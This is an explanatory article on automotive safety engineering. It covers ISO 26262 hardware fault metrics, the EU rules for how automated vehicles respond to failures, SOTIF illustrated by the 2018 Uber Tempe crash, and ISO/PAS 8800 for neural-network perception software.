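Diagnostic coverage is the percentage of an element's faults that a safety mechanism can detect and control. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) works through an example from electric power steering. The circuit that drives the steering motor has an estimated 28 failures per billion hours, and an excessive current could turn the wheels without a command. The software compares the measured current with the commanded one and opens a relay to cut the power if the current is implausibly high. Using an annex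 to ISO 26262, the article estimates the coverage of this check at 90%, so about 2.8 failures per billion hours would get past it.

The relay can also fail. If its contacts weld shut, the steering still works normally, so the driver notices nothing. But if the motor circuit later fails, the relay cannot cut the power. The welded relay is a latent fault. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a latent fault as a multiple-point fault (one that does harm only in combination with another) that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects within a set time.

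A second safety mechanism can look for a latent fault by switching the relay on and off each time the car starts. The In Compliance article assumes an average of one start per hour and a typical operating life of 9,500 hours. These assumptions suit a private car better than a robotaxi. A robotaxi that runs for 16 hours a day without a restart gets one relay test per shift and passes 9,500 hours in about 20 months. An analyst who uses the private-car figures for a robotaxi will underestimate how long a latent fault can remain.

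### Three measures of the hardware

Engineers express failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. ISO 26262 defines three metrics for judging whether a design handles random hardware faults well enough.

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that does not lead directly to a violation of the safety goal:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ<sub>SPF</sub> + λ<sub>RF</sub>) / Σλ

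Here λ is the failure rate of each safety-related hardware element, λ<sub>SPF</sub> is the rate of dangerous faults in elements with no safety mechanism, and λ<sub>RF</sub> is the rate of residual faults, which an existing mechanism misses. Despite the name, a higher value is better. The formula counts multiple-point faults as safe. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* suggests that this is why the standard also has a second metric.

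The latent fault metric (LFM) looks at the remaining faults and measures the share that does not stay hidden:

LFM = 1 − Σλ<sub>latent</sub> / Σ(λ − λ<sub>SPF</sub> − λ<sub>RF</sub>)

Both metrics are percentages, so a design with very unreliable parts could still score well. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is an absolute rate, the average probability per hour that such failures violate the safety goal. For low failure rates, and elements that could each violate the goal alone, it is approximately:

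PMHF ≈ Σ λ<sub>i</sub>(1 − DC<sub>i</sub>) + Σ λ<sub>i</sub> · DC<sub>i</sub> · P<sub>i</sub>

DC<sub>i</sub> is the diagnostic coverage of element *i*, and P<sub>i</sub> is the probability that its safety mechanism has already failed. The first sum covers faults that the mechanism misses. The second covers faults that it would have caught if it had been working.

The chipmaker Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* note lists the target values from the 2018 edition:

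| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | ≥ 90% | ≥ 97% | ≥ 99% |
| LFM | ≥ 60% | ≥ 80% | ≥ 90% |
| PMHF | < 100 FIT | < 100 FIT | < 10 FIT |

The standard offers these values as one possible source for a company's own targets. A company may assess each cause of a safety goal violation separately instead of calculating the PMHF. According to In Compliance, the first edition recommended a PMHF target for ASIL B, required one for ASIL C and D, and set none for ASIL A.

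For example, a driving computer might have a failure rate of 1,000 FIT and safety mechanisms that cover 99% of the failures. If every missed failure would violate a safety goal, the rate of dangerous missed failures is 10 FIT. The SPFM is 1 − 10/1,000, or 99%, which just meets the target for ASIL D. But the PMHF is at least 10 FIT and the ASIL D target is below 10, so the computer narrowly misses ASIL D on that measure. It easily meets the PMHF target for ASIL C.

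The LFM also depends on the hardware that does the checking. If the comparator adds 200 FIT and nothing tests it, all 200 FIT are latent and the LFM is 1 − 200/1,190, or 83%, which is enough for ASIL C but not ASIL D. A start-up test that finds 90% of comparator failures reduces the latent part to 20 FIT and raises the LFM to 98%.

That test has much less effect on the PMHF. Over 9,500 hours, double failures would add about 1.9 FIT without it and 0.2 FIT with it, compared with 10 FIT from the missed faults. In Compliance found that missed faults accounted for an even larger share of the probability for the steering circuit, 99.98%. The surest way to bring this computer below 10 FIT is therefore to raise its coverage above 99% or use more reliable parts.

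The PMHF target also covers every part whose failure could violate the safety goal, including sensors, wiring and brakes. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes a control unit rated at 3 FIT, which leaves 7 of the 10 FIT allowed at ASIL D for the other parts. He also warns that automated vehicles need much more powerful hardware than traditional control units, which makes many of the standard's detailed analyses very burdensome or even impossible. The underlying failure data are also uncertain, so a calculated difference between 9 and 11 FIT may mean very little.

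### Software bugs are outside these figures

All three metrics apply only to random hardware faults, not to software bugs. A computer with an SPFM of 99.9% can still run software that brakes for shadows or treats a speed in kilometres per hour as miles per hour.

Duplicating the hardware does not help either. Microchip notes that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures, because both elements have the same faulty behaviour.

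Some checks catch the effects of bugs. A watchdog can catch a program that hangs, and a plausibility check could reject a speed limit of 80 km/h if the camera has just read a 50 km/h sign. But nobody can calculate what percentage of unknown bugs such a check covers, because there is no list of them.

### What EU law requires when something fails

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 is binding on manufacturers that seek EU approval for a fully automated vehicle. Section 4 of its Annex II requires the automated driving system (ADS) to diagnose its own faults and failures, respond to malfunctions elsewhere in the vehicle, and evaluate whether it can still perform the entire driving task.

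If a fault does not significantly compromise performance, the ADS must respond safely but need not stop. The regulation's definition of a control strategy includes temporary restrictions such as a lower maximum speed, so a van that loses one of several overlapping cameras might continue slowly. If a failure prevents the ADS from driving, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must account for the remaining performance.

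As soon as the ADS detects a major failure, it must alert the occupants, any on-board or remote operator, and other road users, for instance through the hazard lights.

Under Section 5, the vehicle should aim to slow down at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure. The vehicle may leave the MRC only after the ADS's self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone.

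Neither section gives a maximum detection time or a minimum diagnostic coverage. The manufacturer has to justify its own values, and an assessor judges them. The regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262, so that voluntary standard's metrics and timing rules are likely to come up in the assessment.

### Why a car may need to keep driving after a failure

A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. If something important fails, the car must still brake, steer and monitor the road until it has stopped. Switching everything off would leave it rolling with nobody in control. An automated vehicle therefore needs at least some fail-operational functions, which continue to work after a failure, if only for a limited time.

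A single lockstep pair cannot keep operating after a fault. When its cores disagree, the comparator cannot determine which one is right, so the safe response is to ignore both. Designers can add a second pair that takes over, or use three computers and accept the result that at least two agree on. Either solution adds expense and requires more space and power.

The backup also has to survive whatever disabled the main system. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) uses fault-containment regions, which are sets of subsystems that share resources and that a single fault can affect. Two computers on one power supply belong to the same region, so one blown fuse can disable both. The paper's fault model also distinguishes a faulty region that the system has silenced from one that is "out of control". The second is more dangerous because a computer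 that keeps sending false steering commands can interfere with its replacement.

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 made similar distinctions in its advice on software errors. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), the standard highly recommended only one mechanism for ASIL C, graceful degradation, in which the system gives up less important functions to preserve the essential ones. For ASIL D, it also highly recommended independent parallel redundancy.

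EU law lists possible provisions but does not prescribe an architecture. The provisions include a partial system, a separate backup, diverse systems that perform the same function, and removal of some automated functions. A manufacturer that chooses a backup must explain how the changeover works and what the backup cannot do.

A car that keeps more of its functions after a fault has a better choice of places to stop. If it can only brake, it must stop in its lane, perhaps in a tunnel or on a level crossing. If its sensors and steering work for another minute, it may reach a lay-by. The stopping manoeuvre can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, then dragged them while trying to pull over.

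Frequent false alarms are a problem too, because they cause unnecessary stops. If a monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will make 100 such stops daily. The EU approval tests must therefore confirm that the vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking the lane with too many minimal risk manoeuvres.

### Testing the response by causing faults

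Point 4.1.2 of Annex III, Part 2, requires physical tests of the response to faults, because a backup described in documents may not work in practice. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks how the ADS reacts to a fault in any individual unit. Testers apply the output signals that the unit would produce if it had failed internally, so they do not need to destroy it.

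For a steering-angle sensor, testers might first cut the signal, then freeze it at its last value, then add a constant error of five degrees. The missing signal is the easiest to detect, while the constant error may look plausible for some time. The authority must make sure the tests cover aspects that may affect vehicle control and the information given to users. The results must match the manufacturer's documented hazard analysis.

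These tests are a sample, and the regulation's model report describes them as verification under "single failure". A latent fault followed by a second one may therefore never occur on the test track, so the manufacturer's analysis has to cover such combinations.

The European Commission's March 2026 amendment is more specific about automated valet parking. Its test scenarios include an interrupted wireless link, a disconnected sensor, a fault in the car park's equipment and a disabled vehicle system, where these are relevant to the parking system. In another test, while the car is driving, someone covers a sensor that monitors its path.

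A slowly fading laser or a camera that has shifted by half a degree is a subtler fault than a covered or disconnected sensor. Possenti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano include such faults in their taxonomy of sensor faults and offer free software for simulating them. The taxonomy groups faults into five categories by origin and gives the mechanism, the visible symptom and the affected part of the sensor for each fault. For example, a weakening laser diode shortens the range at which a LiDAR detects objects.

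The software contains 94 routines, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Each modifies recorded sensor data to imitate a symptom at one of four severity levels. Users can schedule bursts of faulty frames and repeat them exactly, and the software labels every frame with the fault's category, severity and affected subsystem. Developers can use these labels to check whether a monitor raised the alarm on the right frames.

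The team ran the routines on Boreas, a public driving dataset, to produce images and scans that show what each category of fault looks like. These examples are qualitative and do not measure how often a driving system would miss a pedestrian or how many faults a monitor would catch. The routines also imitate a fault's symptoms without reproducing the physical breakdown, so their realism depends on how well the team understood each fault, and the team notes that research on radar faults is comparatively limited.

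A score on this toolkit also would not be diagnostic coverage as ISO 26262 defines it, because the score counts every routine equally. A monitor that detects 85 of the 94 routines scores 90%, even if the nine it misses include the most common fault on the road. To estimate coverage, an engineer would have to weight each hardware fault by its failure rate. Environmental faults, such as fog or low sun, have no such rate and fall under SOTIF.

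The paper also argues for diagnosing sensor faults separately from sensor fusion, the technique of combining data from several sensors. Fusion can hide a degraded sensor by relying more on the others, but it does not by itself identify which sensor is faulty or why. The car may then drive well for weeks with less redundancy than its designers intended.

### When the fault seems to have gone

Some faults come and go. For example, vibration might loosen a radar connector so that it loses contact at 100 km/h. The car detects the loss and stops on the hard shoulder. Without the vibration, the connector makes contact again, and a self-check finds nothing wrong. The EU rule allows the car to drive on once a self-check has confirmed that the cause is no longer present, but here the connector is still loose and could lose contact again at the same speed a few minutes later.

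Section 5 sets no standard for that self-check. One manufacturer might let the car restart itself after every successful self-check, while another might require a workshop inspection after the second identical fault. The EU rule would allow either if the manufacturer persuaded the authority that its self-check identifies the cause.

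## What does SOTIF require when nothing is broken?

A vehicle's self-checks look for parts and programs that have stopped working properly, so they have nothing to detect when a car hits someone while every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers those cases. ISO describes this voluntary standard as an argument framework with guidance. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret a situation, from emergency braking to Level 5 automation, but not to established systems such as airbags.

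Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the specified function is safe and look for departures from the specification. This works well for a brake, because they can write down what it should do, but nobody can write a complete specification for detecting everyone who might step into the road.

ISO first published its guidance in 2019 as a specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which dealt mainly with emergency braking and Level 1 and 2 assistance. The 2022 standard covers every level of automation and adds a clause on what happens after customers start using the function.

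### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental ADS, supervised by an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The ADS had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

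| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified the woman | Where the ADS expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
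| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; the ADS recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; the ADS sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The ADS predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the ADS discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

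Correct classification might not have been enough either. The ADS was designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS suppressed braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

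The recorded speeds suggest that removing the one-second delay, the best-known part of this sequence, would have helped little on its own. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the ADS recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h. But with the limit of 5 m/s³ on how quickly braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration, so it would have hit her at about 56 km/h. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same rough calculation gives 37 km/h. The ADS lost more time earlier, in the 4.4 seconds between first detecting the woman and recognising the emergency.

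The operator was looking down for most of that time while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

### From specification to monitoring

ISO 21448 did not apply to Uber's car, because the standard covers vehicles in series production and even the 2019 specification came out after the crash. The case still shows the purpose of each step in the process.

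Developers first specify the function, its ODD and the known limits of its sensors and algorithms. Uber allowed its ADS to drive in Tempe day and night at up to 72 km/h, on urban and rural roads other than highways. A SOTIF specification for those roads would also have to cover pedestrians who cross between junctions.

The team then identifies hazards, much as in the HARA of ISO 26262, but looks for dangerous behaviour that can occur without a malfunction. It also decides how much remaining risk is acceptable.

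Developers next look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. ISO (2022) distinguishes an insufficiency of specification, such as the missing goal for pedestrians, from a performance insufficiency, such as the unstable classification. The triggering condition in Tempe was a person crossing outside a crosswalk at night with a bicycle that had no side reflectors. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on a highway.

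The search includes foreseeable misuse. Switching on a motorway function in town is what ISO calls direct misuse, because it may trigger the dangerous behaviour. Falling asleep while supervising is indirect misuse, because it does not cause the car's mistake but leaves the driver unable to correct it.

If the car's response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, the team modifies the function. It can improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to a person or make misuse harder. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassification and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. Restricting the ODD is often the fastest remedy, but it protects people only if the car stays inside the ODD. After modifying the function, the team updates the specification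 and repeats the analysis, because a change can introduce a new weakness. For example, a car that brakes more readily for pedestrians may also brake more often for shadows.

The next step is verification, in which testers check the sensors, the planning algorithm, the actuators and the complete system against scenarios they already know to be dangerous. They also use long road tests and simulation to search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of. The team weighs the results and recommends for or against release. After release, the manufacturer monitors the fleet and resolves new problems, which can require the team to return to the specification.

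### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the team knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2. A successful modification then moves it to Area 1, while restricting the ODD keeps the car out of that scenario. A test that finds safe behaviour in a new scenario moves that scenario from Area 4 to Area 1.

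Scenarios can move the other way too. A software update may make a previously safe response unsafe, which will go unnoticed until a test or a crash reveals it. Electric scooters may appear in a city where the developers tested only with bicycles. The areas therefore apply to one version of the software in one environment at one time.

It can also be hard to say what a company "knows". Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Yet the software had no goal for jaywalkers. A scenario belongs in Area 2 only when someone connects the situation on the road with the weakness in the system, so test drivers, trainers and software designers need to share what they know.

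Area 3 is the hardest to judge because nobody can list what is in it. If testers drive 100,000 km and find ten new kinds of dangerous scene, many more probably remain. If they find no more in the next 100,000 km, they have some reason for confidence, but only about the roads and weather they tested in.

### Unsafe control without a failed component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from component failures, so it is less useful when the danger comes from how working components interact. Many SOTIF teams therefore use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes STPA as a way to find both malfunctions and SOTIF hazards by modelling controllers, sensors, actuators, human operators and their surroundings.

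Analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazard that leads to it, such as a car on a collision course with a person. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give each command and what information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give the command when the situation requires it.
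- The controller gives it when it creates a danger.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Finally, they work out how a controller could come to act in this way. Often it has a wrong picture of the situation.

In the Tempe car, both the ADS and the operator could command the brakes. An analyst asking when late braking would be dangerous might write, "The ADS withholds braking for one second while a person is in the car's path and the operator is not watching." The analyst would then check what information each controller had. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator, but the company used the video for occasional checks afterwards. The operator got no alert when the one-second delay began. Each controller could therefore wait for the other to brake. The analysis would lead to a safety constraint,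 such as a rule that the ADS must not delay emergency braking unless it has confirmed that the operator is watching the road.

An FMEA could easily miss this. The timer that suppressed braking did what its designers intended, so it had no failure mode to record. A careful FMEA might have caught the wrong classifications, since "output wrong" is a standard failure mode, but the dependence between the ADS and the operator lies outside any single component.

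STPA gives no probabilities, so a team still needs tests and traffic data to find out how often each dangerous situation occurs. STPA can also produce a long list of unsafe control actions, and it will miss any controller that the analysts left out of the diagram.

### How much risk is acceptable?

An acceptance criterion defines the level of risk the team considers reasonable. ISO's examples include a maximum number of incidents per hour and a rate of one accident per *X* kilometres derived from traffic statistics. A criterion can also be physical. To limit how strongly a lane-keeping assistant may steer by mistake, a team could compare the effect with that of a gust of side wind, which drivers already handle.

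A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the car meets the criterion. One example is an endurance run of *Y* hours with no hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets, such as one for motorways and another for junctions at night.

Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for choosing a criterion. GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A positive risk balance means that the safety benefits outweigh any new risks. ALARP means reducing risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. The principles can give different answers. A car that prevents ten crashes for every two of a new kind that it causes has a positive risk balance, but ALARP would still require its maker to prevent the new crashes if the remedy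 were cheap.

### What a clean test record proves

The earlier bound of about 3/*T* for *T* failure-free hours has an equivalent for distance. Suppose hazardous events occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving *N* kilometres without one is:

P(0 events) = e<sup>−λ*N*</sup>

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

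e<sup>−λ*N*</sup> = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

The team can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*N*, because a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring at any higher rate.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. To support a claim that it meets this target, a company would need to drive 3 million kilometres without such an event. This takes 50 days if 100 test cars each drive 600 km a day. If one event occurs, the upper bound on the event rate rises to about 4.74/*N*, where *N* is the number of kilometres driven, so the company needs 4.74 million kilometres in total.

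Rarer events take much longer to test for. Human drivers in many rich countries have on the order of one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. To test against that criterion, the same fleet would need to drive 300 million kilometres, which would take nearly 14 years.

Uber's test driving shows how little a clean record can prove. By the day of the crash, its test cars had covered the 18-kilometre Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 900,000 km. Even if the same software had driven every kilometre without hitting a pedestrian, Uber could have ruled out only rates above one such collision per 300,000 km.

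The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The software, sensors and vehicle stay the same throughout.
- Traffic, roads and weather stay the same, and the test kilometres represent the kilometres that customers will drive.
- Events are independent, so that one weakness does not cause a cluster of them in a single storm.
- The team defines an event in advance and detects every one.

These assumptions rarely hold for long. A company that releases new software every four weeks never completes a 50-day test of any version. It may argue that a small update leaves most of the evidence valid, but mileage alone cannot show that. Driving conditions also change with the seasons and as cities rebuild junctions, and testing mostly in dry weather reveals little about how the software handles snow.

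Counting events is also difficult. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and Uber's car was the striking vehicle in two. An engineer could count 37, two or zero events, depending on how an event is defined. Supervised testing makes counting harder, because an operator who brakes in time prevents the event the team wants to count. The team then has to estimate, usually in simulation, whether the car would have crashed.

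A team can reduce the mileage needed for validation by setting targets for events that are more frequent than collisions. For example, it can count late detections of pedestrians and estimate what fraction would lead to a collision, but the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Sorting the causes of the Tempe crash

NTSB did not sort its findings by ISO standard. Applying the standards' definitions gives the following result:

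| Factor | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classification kept changing | SOTIF | The perception system reached a limit of its performance |
| Earlier positions discarded after reclassification | SOTIF | The design specified this |
| No crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks | SOTIF | The specification had a gap |
| Delayed and restricted emergency braking | SOTIF | The braking rules worked as intended but were inadequate |
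| Volvo's own emergency braking switched off | Company safety management; partly ISO 26262 | Uber removed a layer of protection; the brake computer could not prioritise two competing commands |
| Operator watching a phone | SOTIF and company safety management | The misuse was foreseeable, and Uber rarely checked for it |
| One operator instead of two | Company safety management | Uber removed a second observer to run more cars |
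| No safety division or formal safety plan | Company safety management | Nobody had the sole job of assessing the risk of road testing |

No factor belongs to ISO 26262 alone. A perfect search for broken parts and coding mistakes would have left the main causes in place.

SOTIF analysis alone would not have been enough either. A SOTIF team could have listed distraction as a hazard, but someone at Uber still had to act on it. The company knew operators were misusing their phones, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine. But it had moved from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, and it could not document how often it checked the videos.

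Uber had switched off the Volvo system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake computer was not designed to choose between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensor performance, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but the result supports NTSB's conclusion that switching the system off increased the risk. NTSB expected an experimental ADS to have serious limitations and thought the danger to the public depended on how Uber guarded against them.

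### Where ISO 26262 ends and SOTIF begins

The table puts the discarded positions under SOTIF because Uber's design called for discarding them. Suppose another company had specified that its software must keep an object's earlier positions, and a programmer forgot to implement this. That company's car would behave identically to Uber's, but it would have a systematic fault under ISO 26262.

The definitions also overlap, because both systematic faults and functional insufficiencies can originate in the specification. ISO acknowledges that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies" as systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because they call for different measures. Reviewing code against its requirements will find the programmer's omission, but finding a requirement nobody wrote takes scenario analysis and road testing.

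The separation makes practical sense, but it can leave a gap between two teams. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argued in February 2026 that companies should evaluate ISO 26262, SOTIF and the AI specification ISO/PAS 8800 together. They warned against assuming that a component rated "QM" under ISO 26262, meaning it needs no ASIL, is also free of SOTIF hazards.

One example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, and the software wrongly places it on the motorway. The software then offers the function, and the driver accepts. The car calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

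The ISO 26262 analysis in the paper rates this S2, E2 and C2, for a total of 6, which gives QM. The SOTIF analysis also gives S2 and C2, but it requires an assessment of the remaining risk because both values are above zero. The paper attributes the QM rating to the driver's responsibility for using the function in the right place. Judging by the ratings, though, the reason appears to be low exposure, since the total would be 8, which gives ASIL B, if the same situation were common (E4). At this stage, the SOTIF analysis keeps a hazard even if the situation is rare.

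The example shows that the two analyses can reach different conclusions about the same function, but the paper assumes, without showing, that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. Its illustrative numbers allow the location software one false classification per ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 km. To meet the example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, no more than one false classification in 1,000 could lead to such an event, and the paper offers no evidence for that ratio.

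Joint evaluation could create more work, since most perception software would need a full SOTIF assessment whatever its ASIL. But ISO 21448 never exempted QM components, so the paper mainly proposes work the standard already covers. A joint review could also assign each weakness to one team and record why, which would matter more than whether the weakness is called a fault or an insufficiency.

The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The standard's published scope still excludes "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series".

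## How do the rules treat learned software whose errors have no faulty line of code?

ISO 26262 and SOTIF both depend on a specification, but people write only part of the specification for a trained neural network. The rest is implicit in the examples the network learned from, so it fits neither standard well. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to such software, and following it is voluntary.

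### Why a trained network strains the earlier methods

To build a network that finds people in camera pictures, developers collect many pictures, and annotators draw a box around each person. A training program then adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's boxes match the annotators' closely enough. Nobody writes a rule for what a person looks like. If the annotators skipped people in wheelchairs, the network may learn to ignore them, and no requirements document will show the error.

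Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so running it on a single picture can execute every statement. Reviewers also cannot trace a particular weight to a requirement.

Corrections are also less predictable. A programmer who repairs the confusion between kilometres and miles changes one routine, but retraining can change every weight, and it may fix some errors while introducing others, which engineers call regressions. Suppose a network finds 9,900 of the 10,000 people in a test set, and 9,930 after retraining. Retraining may have fixed 80 of the 100 old misses and added 50 new ones. If most of the new misses are children near the kerb, the car could be more dangerous even though its score improved.

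### One missed road worker

Suppose a driverless van at dusk hits a road worker who is kneeling beside an open manhole. Its self-checks found nothing wrong. The team should first rule out an ordinary bug, such as a routine in the van that scales pictures differently from the training program. If there is no such bug, at least five explanations remain:

| Candidate cause | What may have happened | Test that would separate it |
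|---|---|---|
| Downstream planning | The network reported the worker, but later software discarded or ignored the report | Read the logged detections, then replay the scene with a perfect detection and see whether the van brakes |
| Sensor limit | The worker covered too few pixels or disappeared in the gloom | Ask people to find the worker in the raw recording, then repeat the scene with a better camera |
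| Wrong labels | Annotators marked kneeling workers as equipment | Have new annotators label a sample without seeing the old labels, then retrain on the corrected set |
| Missing data | The training set contained almost no kneeling people | Retrain with added pictures of kneeling people, and separately with the same number of unrelated pictures |
| Unsuitable training objective | Training penalised a missed person nearby no more than a missed parked car far away | Keep the pictures and labels, change only the penalty and retrain |

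The tests at the top take little effort, and they can save the team from retraining a network that was not at fault. The three retraining tests are slower and harder to interpret. Training usually involves random choices, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different networks, and the team has to repeat each run several times.

A successful repair does not prove what caused the error either. Adding a thousand pictures of kneeling workers might fix an error caused by the penalty, because the added pictures give kneeling workers more influence on the total. The error may also have had several causes.

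Different older standards would cover different explanations. The sensor limit falls under SOTIF, with the kneeling posture and the dusk as triggering conditions. The wrong labels look more like a systematic fault, since they come from a human mistake. ISO avoids having to choose between these categories by including "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements in the scope of PAS 8800.

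### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Its lifecycle starts when a learned component is given a safety requirement, and the first task is to make that requirement testable. For the van, "do not hit people on the road" might become a maximum rate of failing to detect people within 60 metres, with separate limits for daylight and dusk. The company would set these limits itself. ISO states that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for the document to give detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk.

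Each dataset has its own lifecycle within the larger one, covering safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the safety analysis for the van, engineers would identify which gaps in the pictures could lead to someone being hurt. A data requirement might then be that the pictures include people kneeling, sitting and lying down, at several distances and in poor light. Engineers would verify that the dataset contains these pictures and that they are correctly labelled, and validate that the pictures resemble the streets where the van will drive. A missing requirement is as hard to spot as in ordinary software, because a dataset can meet every written requirement and still have no pictures of people kneeling.

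For error analysis, PAS 8800 provides a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a way to classify errors by their effect on safety. Missing a worker 20 metres ahead matters more than missing one behind a fence, although an ordinary accuracy score counts them equally. An annex gives an example of STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions.

The company then writes an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim that the learned component is safe enough. PAS 8800 allows both quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning, and includes an example structure. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding explicit counterarguments, known as defeaters, which the company must either refute or accept as remaining risk. One defeater for the van would be that its test pictures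 came from the same streets as its training pictures, so the test score overstates how well the network handles a new town.

For the period after release, the provisions on operation cover collecting field data, evaluating the risk it reveals, choosing countermeasures and periodically re-examining the assurance argument. If the countermeasure is retraining, the new network is validated and approved before it goes into the cars.

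### How it changes the two older standards

PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions. One annex analyses the gaps that machine learning creates in ISO 26262. ISO's August 2024 draft of that annex covered Part 4, on the whole system, and Part 6, on software. Another annex covers how to identify software units in systems built on neural networks. Part 6 requires unit tests, but a unit could be the whole network, one layer or the library that does the arithmetic. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient by itself for some simple AI.

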